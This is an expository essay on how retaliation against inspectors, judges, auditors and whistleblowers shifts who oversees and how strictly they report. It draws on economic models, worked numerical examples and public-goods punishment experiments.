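# Retaliation against overseers and the long-run selection of compliant oversight

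## What retaliation can change: who oversees, and what they report

Retaliation against overseers is the punishment of people or organisations for what they find or report while checking someone else. It can occur wherever the party being inspected has some power over the inspector. A company pays its own auditor, a government can dismiss the official who investigates its departments, and an artificial intelligence (AI) developer decides which outside testers may examine its systems. Economists, political scientists and sociologists have studied parts of the subject, mostly under names such as collusion, judicial independence and whistleblowing. Their work bears on how retaliation can change, over the long run, who does the checking and how much of what they see they report.

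Suppose an inspector samples the parts a factory makes and reports that too many are faulty. The plant's manager has the power to end the inspector's contract and does so. The other inspectors hear about it within the week. A few months later, a successor whom the manager helped choose opens the same file.

The inspector is an overseer, meaning a person, organisation or AI system whose task is to check another party and report what is wrong. The manager is the overseen party. Ending the contract was retaliation, which is harm that someone does to an overseer because of what the overseer found or reported. Reassignment, lost business, lost access and public attacks also count. Strictness is how likely an overseer is to report a violation they see, so an inspector who sees ten faulty batches and reports eight is stricter than one who sees ten and reports four. Oversight at the factory is compliant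 if inspectors still take their samples and file their forms on time, but report less than the evidence warrants whenever the manager would object. An inspector who invents faults is inaccurate, which is different from being lenient or strict.

Economists usually use different terms for such arrangements. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes three parties: a principal who wants the checking done but cannot do it alone, a supervisor who does it, and an agent whose work is checked. In the factory, the principal is the owner. The term "principal" can mislead, because the powerful party may be the one being checked. When a president dismisses an official who audits the government, the president is the agent, and the principal is the legislature or the public.

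Tirole's example was an engineer who samples a worker's output. If the principal pays the engineer a fixed salary whatever the report contains, the engineer has no reason to lie. But if the worker can reward the engineer in ways the principal cannot see, both gain by hiding faults. In the simplest version, where the principal observes only that the goods arrived, the engineer's reports become useless and the principal would do better not to hire an engineer. Tirole was thinking of favours and side payments, but a threat works in much the same way, because a fixed salary no longer protects honesty once the overseen party can cut off that salary.

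### Changed people and changed behaviour

After the dismissal, the factory's inspectors may report fewer faults because they are different people. This is the composition effect, a change in average strictness that comes from who holds the posts. The manager may remove strict inspectors or pick lenient successors, but strict inspectors may also resign and strict candidates may stop applying. The chilling effect is a change in what the same inspectors report because they expect retaliation. Fear can cause either effect, since an inspector who resigns out of fear changes who holds the posts, while one who stays and keeps quiet changes what is reported.

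The arithmetic that connects them is an identity, true by definition. Sort the overseers into types, and write s for each type's share of the posts and r for the rate at which that type reports the violations it sees. If every type sees violations equally often, average reporting is

R = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … ,

so any change in R must come from changed shares, changed rates or both. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 200 inspectors each see one violation before a wave of dismissals and one after it.

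| Type | Inspectors before | Reporting rate before | Inspectors after | Reporting rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 80% | 50 | 60% |
| Lenient | 100 | 40% | 150 | 30% |

Reports fall from 120 to 75. If we change the people first and hold the reporting rates fixed, reports drop to 100, so composition accounts for 20 of the 45 lost reports and chilling for 25. If we lower the rates first, chilling accounts for 30 and composition for only 15. Neither order is the right one, because the two effects overlap. A strict inspector who has left cannot also start reporting less. Analysts commonly average the two results.

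The demographers Vaupel and Canudas Romo (2002) proved a general form of this calculation in *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*. The change in any average equals the average change within groups plus a covariance term, which is positive when the groups with high values are the ones that grow. Between 1991 and 1997, the overall death rate in the Netherlands rose by 0.012 per thousand people a year. Death rates at given ages fell by an average of 0.075, but the ageing of the population added 0.087. A steady number of reports from a body of overseers could similarly hide opposite changes in who oversees and what they report.

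*Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) measured how much a change in pay, rather than punishment, altered workers' behaviour and how much it altered who worked there. It studied Safelite Glass, a company that installs car windows, as it moved its workers from hourly wages to pay per piece. Output per worker rose by about 36 percent in that working paper, and by 44 percent in the version published later (Lazear, 2000). More than half of the gain in the working paper came from the average worker producing more. Some of the rest came from productive workers staying longer and from better recruits. The new incentive changed behaviour and membership in the same direction, which is a reason to expect the same of retaliation, though the relative sizes may not carry over at all. These effects are usually harder to measure in oversight, because a fault that an inspector ignores usually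 leaves no record, unlike an installed window.

### How long each effect lasts

The two effects need different remedies. An overseer who holds back out of fear may speak up again once the threat is lifted, but lifting it doesn't bring back the overseers who left or make their lenient successors strict.

Evidence from Argentina's Supreme Court suggests that the same people change their conduct as the danger shifts. Helmke (2002), in *The Logic of Strategic Defection*, coded 7,562 votes that individual justices cast between 1976 and 1995 in cases where the government had a stake. The constitution promised justices life tenure, but new governments routinely removed their predecessors' appointees, and justices lasted 5.6 years on average. Votes against the government rose significantly as weak governments, both military and elected, neared their end. A change in the court's membership can't easily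 explain this, because the votes came from justices whom those same governments had appointed. Helmke argues that the justices were protecting themselves from the next government, which is less comforting than a recovery of independence would be.

Changes in personnel can outlast the government that made them. In 2017–18 Poland's Law and Justice government rebuilt the council that nominates the country's judges, so that its members were chosen by politicians instead of mainly by judges. The Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the council was not impartial or independent. Law and Justice lost power in December 2023, but in 2026 the status of around 3,000 judges nominated by the council was still unsettled. President Karol Nawrocki had just vetoed a bill to resolve it, according to Notes From Poland, in *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges*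 (2026). The daily Rzeczpospolita, in *Neosędziowie mają stracić stanowiska. Senat przyjął ustawę praworządnościową* (2026), put the number at about 3,300, including trainee judges. The case is more about appointments than retaliation, and the fact that these judges remain in office doesn't show how they rule.

Paperwork may also carry an effect forward. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, modelled reports of wrongdoing in Britain's National Health Service, where managers change posts often. Each new manager inherits a file that lists outcomes without the reasoning behind them. An old entry of "unsubstantiated" might mean that the report was false, or only that no colleague dared to back it. A manager who cannot tell which will reasonably trust the next report a little less, and each later manager will trust reports less still. In the model, this decline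 depends on turnover, because managers who remember their own decisions learn nothing new from the file. Ercole derives the process from assumptions and does not estimate how large the effect is.

Selection also makes fear harder to detect. Once the strictest inspectors are gone, those who remain may truthfully say that nobody threatens them, because they were never going to report anything that would provoke a threat.

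### Reading a fall in reports

Suppose the factory's inspectors filed 120 reports last year and 75 this year. The manager will say that quality has improved, and that could be true. The number of reports equals the number of violations, multiplied by the share that overseers notice, multiplied by the share of noticed violations that they report. Only the last factor measures strictness. Cutting staff lowers the share noticed, and so does replacing experienced inspectors with beginners who would report violations if they could recognise them. Good oversight can also reduce the number of reports by deterring violations. Vaupel and Canudas Romo add that the data may be wrong, which analysts should rule out first.

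In an interview with Knowable Magazine, the sociologist Patrick Bergemann described reporting as a two-stage process in which a person first has to recognise that something worth reporting has happened, and then decides whether to report it. Other people influence both stages. If everyone else in the room acts as though nothing is wrong, a witness may conclude that nothing is. An inspector in an office where people have learned to be careful may therefore stop seeing certain faults as faults. This can happen without the inspector ever feeling afraid, so a survey that asks about fear could miss it.

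To estimate how strict overseers are, we need to know how many violations they saw, including those they didn't report. For crime, the US Department of Justice estimates that about half of violent offenses go unreported. Bergemann and a colleague used a 2010 survey of US federal employees in which nearly 3,000 of about 40,000 respondents knew of wrongdoing by a coworker. The reporting rate should be calculated from those 3,000, because counting people who knew of none as silent would make the workforce look far more timid than it was.

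Report counts may also mislead by staying steady while the important reports disappear. Brian (2015), testifying to the US Senate for the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, said that some offices of inspectors general (the officials who audit and investigate US government agencies from within) carry out as many audits and investigations under a temporary head as under a permanent one. But current and former staff had told the group that temporary heads, some of whom want the permanent job, tend to favour short, uncontroversial projects. These staff accounts are insiders' impressions.

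Reports can also increase without oversight improving. Bergemann noted that false accusations multiply where authorities punish people with little investigation. In Ercole's model, employment protection for whistleblowers can increase the number of reports without increasing the share that management upholds, because colleagues who corroborate a report still expose their own conduct to scrutiny. Overseers may also report least where a report would have the most effect. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel analysed a principal who relies on messages from a monitor whom the agent can threaten. If the principal responds too readily to each message, the agent can use the response to target threats, and the monitor stops sending messages.

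### When removal is proper

Some overseers should be removed. An inspector may take bribes, miss obvious faults or pursue a grudge against one manager, and a rule against removing any overseer would protect that inspector along with the honest ones. Brian, whose organisation campaigns for stronger inspectors general, said in the same testimony that it would be extremely troubling to remove an aggressive inspector general without good reason, but appropriate and arguably beneficial to remove one for serious misconduct or press an ineffective one to resign.

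A dismissal that follows a critical report does not by itself prove retaliation. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because an overseer who reports often will nearly always have a recent critical report on file, whatever the reason for the dismissal. A comparison with how the overseen party treated other overseers who had the same failings but wrote friendlier reports is stronger evidence. Sometimes there is also direct evidence of motive. Ercole recounts an employment tribunal's finding that the chairman and three directors of the Countess of Chester Hospital in England had conspired to remove a chief executive who had made legally protected disclosures about the board's conduct. They offered a settlement on condition that the chief executive withdrew the disclosures, and they deleted messages.

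Many complaints against the overseer do not prove that the overseer is at fault either. In Ercole's model, colleagues can produce complaints, incident reports and negative testimony to make a genuine reporter look vexatious, and a later reader has trouble telling these records from honest ones.

In the Polish dispute, the same removals could reasonably be described in very different ways. Supporters of the vetoed bill wanted to undo appointments by a body that Polish and European courts had found to lack independence. Nawrocki objected that the bill would "divide judges into better and worse" and undercut the president's constitutional power to appoint them. Removing overseers chosen by a previous government can restore independent oversight or give the new government control of it, and counting the judges who lose their posts can't distinguish the two.

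### What each kind of study can identify

In an experiment, the researcher knows where the faults are and can assign the threat of punishment at random. This cleanly separates the effect of fear from that of selection, but the participants risk only a small payment, not a career. Records that follow named people through a change, such as Lazear's and Helmke's, come closest to separating the two effects in real institutions. However, they rarely include violations that overseers saw and let pass, and they do not settle motives. Helmke (2009), for example, asks whether a judge who rules for the government agrees with it or fears reprisal. Surveys can reach witnesses who kept silent, but they depend on people's own accounts and often miss those who have already left. Case collections show how retaliation unfolds but are a poor guide to how common it is. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office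 from 30 Case Studies* (2026) reports that between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, but it covers only people who spoke up and whose stories became known, so the figure cannot be applied to overseers in general. Mass removals have a clear date and greatly change who holds the posts. But the government that carries them out usually changes budgets, caseloads and policy in the same months, so a before-and-after comparison needs a group of similar overseers whom the removals did not affect.

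## Models of how removal changes a body of overseers

A body of overseers can become much more lenient without any of its members changing how they work. Suppose 100 inspectors each see one serious violation a year. Half are strict and report 80 percent of the violations they see, and half are lenient and report 20 percent. Each time an inspector files a report, there is a one-in-four chance that the manager will dismiss them. Replacements arrive at once, and half of them are strict.

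In the first year the inspectors file 50 reports, 40 of which come from the strict half. The manager therefore dismisses 10 strict inspectors on average and only 2.5 lenient ones. Because half of the newcomers are lenient, the strict share falls to about 46 percent, and average reporting falls from 50 percent to about 48. A change that small would be hard to notice, but the decline continues, to 41 percent after five years and 37 percent after ten. Reporting eventually settles at 32 percent, with 20 strict inspectors left. By then the manager dismisses four strict and four lenient inspectors a year, and four of each replace them.

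The resting point follows from that balance. Write x for the strict share of the posts, q for the strict share of successors, and d for the yearly dismissal rate of each type. Strict departures equal strict arrivals when

x / (1 − x) = q / (1 − q) × d(lenient) / d(strict).

Here 20 percent of strict inspectors and 5 percent of lenient ones are dismissed each year, so there is one strict inspector for every four lenient ones. This ratio does not depend on the one-in-four chance that a report leads to dismissal. A manager who dismissed inspectors after only one report in twenty would reach the same 32 percent reporting rate, just more slowly. With ordinary turnover, the chance of dismissal does affect the result. If 10 percent of inspectors also retire each year regardless of what they reported, reporting settles at 40 percent under the harsher manager and 46 percent under the milder one.

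If the manager also chooses the successors, so that only 10 percent of them are strict, reporting settles near 22 percent. Most of this drop comes from control over appointments. If inspectors of both types left at equal rates and the manager only picked the replacements, reporting would still fall to 26 percent, which is lower than dismissals alone can push it.

Fear lowers reporting faster than selection does. Suppose half of the successors are again strict, but strict inspectors cut their reporting from 80 to 40 percent as soon as the threat appears. Average reporting drops immediately from 50 to 30 percent, and selection then lowers it to about 27 percent.

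| Situation | Strict share | Violations reported | Dismissals a year per 100 posts | Reporting if the threat then ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, no fear | 50% | 50% | 12.5 | 50% |
| Settled, half of successors strict | 20% | 32% | 8.0 | 32% |
| Settled, a tenth of successors strict | 3% | 22% | 5.4 | 22% |
| Settled, strict inspectors halve their reporting | 33% | 27% | 6.7 | 40% |

The office with frightened inspectors reports less than the one in the second row, but it keeps more of its strict inspectors because staying silent protects them from dismissal. Its reporting also recovers further when the threat ends.

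An office can have few dismissals without being independent. If two offices each encounter 100 violations a year, one that reports half of them at a 10 percent risk of dismissal per report loses five inspectors a year on average, the same number as one that reports a fifth of them at a 25 percent risk. If inspectors are too afraid to report anything, the manager has no reason to dismiss them.

These calculations assume that nobody resigns, that the same kinds of people keep applying, and that colleagues have no effect. Economists have built models that relax each of these assumptions.

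### Threats and the people who take office

*Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models who applies for public office when outsiders can punish officials as well as bribe them. The title, "silver or lead?", is the message that Colombian drug cartels sent to new judges and officials. Punishment in the model includes lawsuits and smear campaigns in the press as well as violence.

Each citizen can earn a private wage equal to their ability. Office pays a fixed wage, w. People apply if they expect office to be worth at least as much as their private job, and the recruiter picks the most able applicant. The officeholder's ability therefore equals what the post is worth to them.

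A pressure group then asks the official for a favour. It offers a bribe, b, for granting it and threatens a punishment, p, for refusing. Granting the favour costs the official c, which may be a guilty conscience or the risk of getting caught. The official agrees if

w + b − c ≥ w − p,

which means that bribe and threat together must at least equal c. The group offers no more than it has to, so b = c − p.

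Suppose the wage is 100, the favour costs the official 30, and the group threatens a punishment of 20. A bribe of 10 is then enough. The official ends up with 80 whether they give in (100 + 10 − 30) or refuse (100 − 20), so nobody who could earn more elsewhere applies. If the group could only bribe, it would have to pay 30, the post would be worth the full 100, and more able people would want it.

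Threats save the group money because it has to pay for a threat only when an official refuses. That makes interference affordable for groups with less at stake, so more groups interfere. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that cheaper threats lead to more corruption and less able officials. The effect of cheaper bribes is ambiguous. Groups that were already active switch from threats to bribes, which makes office more attractive, but other groups become active and also use threats.

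The result is about ability and does not directly address strictness. In the example, corruptible and incorruptible officials both end up with 80, so the threat discourages both equally, and Dal Bó and colleagues note that there is no selection on honesty. For a body of overseers, the model predicts that members will be more likely to miss violations but no more likely to hide them. But the equal payoffs depend on the group having all the bargaining power. If officials could hold out for a larger bribe, office would be worth more to corruptible candidates, giving them more reason to apply than honest ones.

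In an extension of the model, the damage could sustain itself because the quality of law enforcement each year depends on the ability of the previous year's officials. Weak officials enforce the law poorly, which makes threats easier and deters able candidates from the next round. Each group of officials is worse than the last if enforcement is below a certain threshold, but above it the system improves until it settles at a good level. A temporary crackdown on threats could therefore bring a permanent improvement if it raised enforcement above the threshold.

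Evidence on pay gives some reason not to put too much weight on who applies. *Plata y Plomo* (Pulejo and Querubín, 2023) found that better-paid politicians were more likely to prevent corruption in public procurement, and that criminal groups responded with more violence against them. Corruption fell because incumbents changed their behaviour, not because selection improved. The study looked at wages rather than threats, so it doesn't test the model's main prediction, but it shows that the effect on behaviour can be larger than the effect on selection.

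### Subordinates who report what the superior expects

Reports can drift towards a superior's opinion even if the superior wants the truth. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, analysed firms that judge their workers subjectively. The economist Robin Hanson describes the set-up in his Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men*. A boss needs to estimate some number. An employee can investigate it, and working harder makes the employee's estimate more accurate. The boss also has an estimate, but a rougher one. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can reward hard work only by paying more for answers close to the boss's own.

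Suppose an inspector estimates from a careful sample that 12 percent of parts are faulty. If the inspector has no idea what the boss thinks, the best report is 12, because the boss's own estimate, even if rough, is probably near the truth. But if the inspector has overheard the boss guess 4 percent, a report of 12 will look careless, and the inspector does better to report a number closer to 4. An inspector who knows the boss's figure exactly has no reason to take a sample.

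The reward that makes people work hard also makes them conform. Prendergast shows that a firm may do better without incentive pay, accepting less effort in exchange for honest reports. The desire to conform also tends to move decisions to the top of the firm.

This model does not include removal, but it would be easy to add. A boss who renewed the contracts of the inspectors whose reports came closest to the boss's own opinion would gradually fill the office with people who are good at guessing that opinion, and would sincerely believe they were the most accurate inspectors available.

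Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that firms face this trade-off. They show that an optimally designed contract can get a worker both to make the effort and to report truthfully. Such a contract is useful to a boss who wants to know how many parts are faulty. It helps less when the overseen party writes the contract, because a manager who would rather not hear about faults has no reason to offer one like this.

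Kim and Ryu's *Yes-Men and No-Men* is about people who know how accurate their own information is when others don't. Instead of conforming, they may contradict a superior to show others how able they are. So some defiance comes from ambition, and an office with a few loud dissenters may not be especially strict.

### When the response identifies the reporter

An overseen party often cannot see who reported what, but it can see when the authorities turn up. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, final version 2019) models this problem. A manager might tell an inspector, "If the owner ever sends auditors here, I'll get rid of you." If the owner audits only after a report, an audit proves that the inspector talked. The threat is then very effective, and the manager never has to carry it out because the inspector keeps quiet.

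The owner sees no reports from this plant and none from a plant that has no faults. If the owner judges by the number of reports, the faultless plant may even look worse, since its honest manager has no reason to silence anyone and may well receive a few trivial complaints.

The remedy is to make audits a less reliable sign that an inspector filed a report. Suppose 20 inspectors out of 100 file one, and the owner audits 80 percent of the plants with a report and 30 percent of those without. That makes 16 audits with a report and 24 without. If a manager punishes the inspector after every audit, 60 percent of those punished will have reported nothing. Replacing these compliant inspectors is expensive. If the manager instead lets some audits go unpunished, the threat is weaker. Both effects make intimidation less attractive, so reports may increase without any increase in violations.

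Blurring requires the owner in this example to ignore four reports and carry out 24 audits that no report called for. It also requires reports to be confidential, because random audits can't hide from the overseen party who wrote a signed, published finding, such as a company auditor's.

### Colleagues, case files and the turnover ratchet

Ercole also models the reporter's colleagues. When a hospital employee reports a violation, colleagues decide whether to back the report, stay silent or work against the reporter. Management can't observe how serious the violation is, so it upholds the report only if a large enough share of colleagues back it.

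Backing a report takes time, and it also invites investigators to ask what the witness was doing. On a ward where unsafe practice is widespread, the people best placed to testify about it have usually taken part in it. Each colleague must guess what the others will do as well, because supporting a report that management then rejects is worse than having said nothing. Colleagues have slightly different impressions of how serious the violation is, and each backs the report if that impression exceeds a cutoff,

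θ* = (1/B) × [k + φH + s/(1 − s) × Δ].

B is the credit a witness gains, per unit of seriousness, if the report succeeds. k is the trouble of testifying, and φH is the harm from exposing the witness's own conduct. s is the share of colleagues whose support management requires, and Δ is how much better off a silent colleague is than a supportive one if the report fails. The fraction s/(1 − s) arises because a colleague exactly at the cutoff doesn't know how many others will support the report. This colleague treats every level of support, from none to all, as equally likely, and so puts the chance of success at 1 − s.

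With invented values of B = 1, k = 1, φH = 3 and Δ = 2, the cutoff is 6 if management wants half of the colleagues and 10 if it wants three quarters. Colleagues then stay silent about all but the gravest violations, even when they privately believe the report. Protecting the original reporter from dismissal changes nothing in the formula, so it brings no more colleagues forward. Ercole instead proposes an amnesty for witnesses, which would remove φH and lower the cutoff by 3 in both cases. Competition authorities already do something similar by granting immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel who cooperates.

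Some colleagues go further and build a case against the reporter by filing complaints, without management having to ask. Management can then cite the complaints to question the reporter's credibility and reject the report without discussing the violation. The people who complain are formally separate from those who reject the report. Ercole argues that a complaint from a senior colleague can start a cascade. If management responds by opening a procedure, even a neutral one, others learn that such complaints get a hearing.

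These files also contribute to what Ercole calls the turnover ratchet, the decline in trust from one manager to the next. Suppose a new manager thinks the hospital is equally likely to have a good reporting culture, in which 80 percent of reports are genuine, or a poor one, in which 30 percent are. The manager also believes that predecessors properly investigated half of all reports. A report is marked "unsubstantiated" unless someone investigated it and found it genuine. The probability of that entry is therefore 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60 in the good culture and 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85 in the poor one. Each such entry multiplies the manager's odds that the culture is good by 0.60/0.85, or about 0.71.

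The manager's trust in the next report starts at 55 percent. It falls to 51 percent after one entry in the file, 43 after three and 37 after five, and continues to fall towards 30. If management needs more than 30 percent trust before it will act, it eventually rejects every report except those about violations so serious that outsiders could verify them. Complaints planted in the file by colleagues speed up the decline.

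A good reputation for investigating speeds up the ratchet. If the new manager believes that predecessors investigated 90 percent of reports, a single "unsubstantiated" entry lowers trust from 55 to 44 percent, even if nobody investigated that report, because the investigations that did take place make the entry credible.

The model's weak point is its assumption that successors never revise their belief about how often predecessors investigated reports. A manager who noticed that "unsubstantiated" usually meant "ignored" would discount the file. Ercole accepts that this would slow the ratchet but expects it to continue, because the manager still wouldn't know which entries to discount. The model also requires short tenures, which are common. Chief executives of English hospital trusts stay for three to four years on average, and Ercole found similar or shorter tenures in several other countries.

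### When retaliation is costly or exposed

All of these processes weaken if retaliators lose more than they gain. In the model of Dal Bó and colleagues, when threats take more resources to carry out, groups make milder threats, fewer groups try to interfere, and candidates are more able. In the population of inspectors, a manager who loses something with each dismissal will stop dismissing inspectors over minor violations, but will still punish reports that threaten serious losses. A modest loss per dismissal therefore gives little protection to the inspectors whose reports are most important.

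Giving officials legal immunity makes threats against them less effective. During Argentina's financial crisis in 2002, banks could easily take regulators to court over decisions they disliked. The president of the central bank, Mario Blejer, asked for immunity for its directors, partly because the bank was struggling to attract distinguished professionals to its board. Congress refused, and Blejer resigned.

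Immunity protects corrupt officials from true charges as well as honest officials from false ones. Dal Bó and colleagues show that its effect on corruption therefore depends on the courts. Immunity reduces corruption where courts rarely catch corrupt officials and often let false accusations succeed. It increases corruption where courts work well, although it can still attract abler people by making threats against officials milder. The same trade-off applies to rules against removing overseers, which do the most good where the body that would judge a removal is weak or biased.

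Exposure affects silence and active retaliation differently. In Ercole's model, a colleague who builds a case against a reporter leaves signed documents behind. Building the case is never worthwhile, however likely it is to succeed, if the expected harm from later discovery, beyond what a silent bystander would suffer, exceeds the colleague's gain. Silence leaves no such documents, and more exposure makes it less common but doesn't eliminate it. Ercole therefore recommends publishing what happened to each report, under the name of the hospital trust, along with what was later learned about the violation. Publication would also slow the ratchet, since successors could see which "unsubstantiated" reports had turned out to be true.

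People who plan retaliation together are harder to deter this way, because they have already taken secrecy into account. Their main risk is that one of them will talk. If each member has a 10 percent chance of eventually talking, a group of four has a 66 percent chance of keeping its secret and a group of twelve only 28 percent, so Ercole expects such groups to be no larger than necessary. The four directors who conspired at the Countess of Chester Hospital fit that pattern, though one case is weak evidence. An amnesty for the first conspirator to confess would raise the risk for the others.

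Publicizing retaliation can also backfire. Ercole points out that each punishment staff see makes them more confident that management will reject the next report too. Publicity deters retaliators only if someone then penalizes them; otherwise, it mostly helps spread the threat.

### When only committed overseers remain

Severe threats might improve a body of overseers by making the job so unpleasant that only people who believe in it stay. Whether this happens depends on who bears the punishment.

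In a simple model, 100 inspectors have commitment scores spread evenly from 0 to 10. Reporting a violation brings an inspector satisfaction equal to their score, and ignoring one brings an equal amount of shame. The job is worth 3 points more than the next best one, and an inspector who reports a violation suffers retaliation worth 4 points. Nobody leaves, and the 80 inspectors with scores above 2 report what they see.

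If the punishment for reporting rises to 10, inspectors who score below 3 stay and keep quiet, since the threat doesn't affect them. Those between 3 and 7 leave, because silence and reporting are now both worse than quitting. Those above 7 stay and report. These 30 remaining reporters are the most committed people from the original group, but 30 inspectors who never report also remain, so reporting among those who stay falls from 80 percent to 50 percent.

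Suppose instead that the manager leaves the punishment for reporting at 4 but makes the job worse for all the inspectors, by cutting their pay or publicly attacking them as a group, until it is worth no more than the alternative. Inspectors who score below 4 now have no reason to stay, so they leave, and all 60 who remain report. Total reports still fall from 80 to 60 and stay there until someone fills the vacancies. After that, the number of reports depends on who is willing to apply.

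Punishment aimed at reporters drives out many of the people who would report, whereas hardship that falls on everyone can leave a smaller, stricter body of overseers. Blurring the link between reports and audits makes retaliation somewhat more like general hardship, because some of the punishment then falls on inspectors who did not report.

Real cases are hard to interpret with these models. In June 2002 the Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded the resignation of 463 mayors and threatened to kidnap or kill those who refused. Within two months, two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned, according to a press report that Dal Bó and colleagues cite. The mayors who stayed may have been the bravest, the best guarded or the most willing to cooperate with FARC.

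Whoever appoints overseers can also deliberately select for resistance. *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) models politicians who are all honest but can be threatened by interest groups. A rational public then has a reason to elect "strong" leaders and to ignore bad press about their private lives. Dal Bó and colleagues add that a given attack does less harm to a popular politician, though groups still find some threats worthwhile. This kind of strength also protects bad judgement, because an overseer who can ignore a smear can ignore fair criticism too.

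### When the removed overseers were biased

Removing people who file wrong reports can make a body of overseers more accurate, but the models mostly count a lost report as a harm to oversight.

Suppose 10 of every 100 batches of parts are faulty. A careful inspector flags 8 of the faulty batches and 2 of the 90 sound ones. A biased inspector flags the same 8 faulty batches and 36 sound ones. Both report 80 percent of real faults, but 80 percent of the careful inspector's reports are correct, compared with only 18 percent of the biased inspector's. If every report carries the same small risk of dismissal, the biased inspector is roughly four times as likely to be dismissed, so the first dismissals may greatly improve the group's accuracy.

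But under the same rule, a lenient inspector who flags 3 faulty batches and no sound ones is safer than either colleague. Once the biased inspectors have gone, dismissals fall mainly on the careful and strict ones, and the office gradually becomes more lenient, as in the first example. Checking the accuracy of reports won't reveal the change, because every report the lenient inspector files is correct.

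Removing people for errors, not for the number of reports, avoids this if someone other than the manager decides what counts as an error. The choice of that person matters partly because, in Prendergast's model, disagreement with a superior is useful evidence of careless work as long as the inspector doesn't know the superior's opinion. Once the inspector knows it, the same test mostly rewards agreement. Managers in Ercole's model face a similar difficulty, because some reporters really are vexatious and management would lose more than it gained by investigating every report. Rejecting a report can therefore be reasonable even though some rejected reports are true.

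## Experiments that vary who can punish, choose and pay the overseer

The models of removal depend on assumptions about how people respond to threats, and experiments can test some of these directly. Most of the experiments put students at computers for an hour or two and paid them according to how they played. One experiment ran for two years among working auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

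In most of the experiments, students sat at computers for an hour or two and were paid according to how they played. One experiment ran for two years among working auditors in Gujarat, India.

### When punished players can strike back

Economists often study punishment with a public-goods game. Each of four players gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, including the one who contributed it, for a total of 1.6. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens, but a player who keeps all 20 while the other three contribute theirs gets 44. Players typically contribute around half of their tokens at first and less as they repeat the game. In 2000 the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let players pay to fine one another after seeing what each had contributed, and contributions rose.

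Players who fine free riders are unpaid overseers. They check what the others gave and spend their own tokens to penalize those who gave little. In Fehr and Gächter's design, players could not single out whoever had fined them for retaliation.

Nikiforakis (2008) removed this protection in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*. After each round of fines, players learned who had fined them and could fine them back. They retaliated against about a quarter of all fines. Cooperative players became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that couldn't fine anyone.

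An earlier version, Nikiforakis (2004), tested 84 students at Royal Holloway, University of London. In three sessions the computer reshuffled the groups every period, so players had little chance to pursue a grudge. In two of these sessions, players contributed more with fines and retaliation than with neither (6.8 against 4.0 tokens, and 5.8 against 3.2). In the third, they contributed less (2.5 against 3.6). In a control session where nobody could retaliate, fines raised the average contribution from 6.9 tokens to 10.4. The control group was more generous to begin with, so the comparison is rough. But in the last period its members still gave 9.3 tokens when they could fine each other, while players who faced retaliation gave 3.1.

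A second round of fines can also support strict oversight, if players use it to fine those who failed to fine free riders. Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007), in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, separated this use from revenge by varying what players knew. They assigned 120 students at the University of Rennes to fixed groups of four for 20 periods, with six groups playing each of five versions of the game.

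| What players learned after the first round of fines | Further rounds of fines | Average contribution (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing they could act on | 0 | 15.5 |
| Who fined the others, but not who fined them | 1 | 16.2 |
| Only who fined them | 1 | 7.2 |
| Who fined whom | 1 | 10.6 |
| Who fined whom | 4 | 9.9 |

Where revenge was the main use for a second round of fines, contributions were 7.2, compared with 15.5 in the game without a second round. Average earnings were 19.9 tokens a period, about what players would have had if nobody had ever contributed or fined anyone. With full information, players could take revenge but could also fine those who had failed to punish, and contributions recovered only to 10.6. The estimates are imprecise because each version had only six groups. The fall from 15.5 to 7.2 is clearly significant, but the fall to 10.6 is only borderline.

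The groups never changed, so all of this came from the same people changing their behavior rather than from a change in who was playing. The version where players learned only who had fined them measured a chilling effect about as directly as a laboratory experiment can. Players who had punished more than average cut back after others took revenge on them, and each point of revenge was followed by about half a point less punishment in the next period.

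The experiment also shows why a count of punishments is a poor measure of strictness. First-round fines were less than half as heavy as in the basic game in two versions, one that let players take revenge and one that tried to prevent it. Where players could take revenge, contributions collapsed, so players were letting free riders go unpunished. Where the design tried to prevent revenge, contributions were higher than in any other version, and there was less to punish.

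Hiding the punishers' identities did not protect them completely. Players who could see only who had fined the others guessed that the same people had fined them too, and retaliated against them. An inspector known for strictness may face the same problem when filing an anonymous report, since the manager can guess who wrote it.

Adding four more rounds of fines made things worse. In one group, player A fined player D five points for contributing nothing. D answered with one point, A replied with three, D with two and A with two more. Players in this version received fines averaging 4.1 points a period, which destroyed 41 percent of their earnings from the contribution stage, not counting the cost of imposing the fines. Some players seem to have saved their fines for the last round, when nobody could respond.

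Open conflict of this kind is less common when people expect it. Nikiforakis and Engelmann (2011), in *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds*, let players keep fining each other for as long as they liked. Players mostly avoided feuds by holding back. When a feud could carry over from one period to the next, they punished free riders much less, and cooperation and earnings gradually declined. An observer who counted only acts of retaliation would have thought these groups peaceful, and would think the same of the office where inspectors are too afraid to give the manager a reason to dismiss them.

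### When retaliation does less damage

Retaliation does not always reduce cooperation. Andrighetto and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, had 192 students at the University of Valencia play 30 rounds in fixed groups of four. In the middle ten rounds they could fine each other and then retaliate. When they could not communicate, they contributed 10.0 tokens on average, only slightly less than the 10.7 in an earlier experiment at the same laboratory that had no retaliation stage. One likely reason is that players in both experiments kept the same identification number throughout, so even in the earlier experiment a player who was fined in one round could take revenge in the next.

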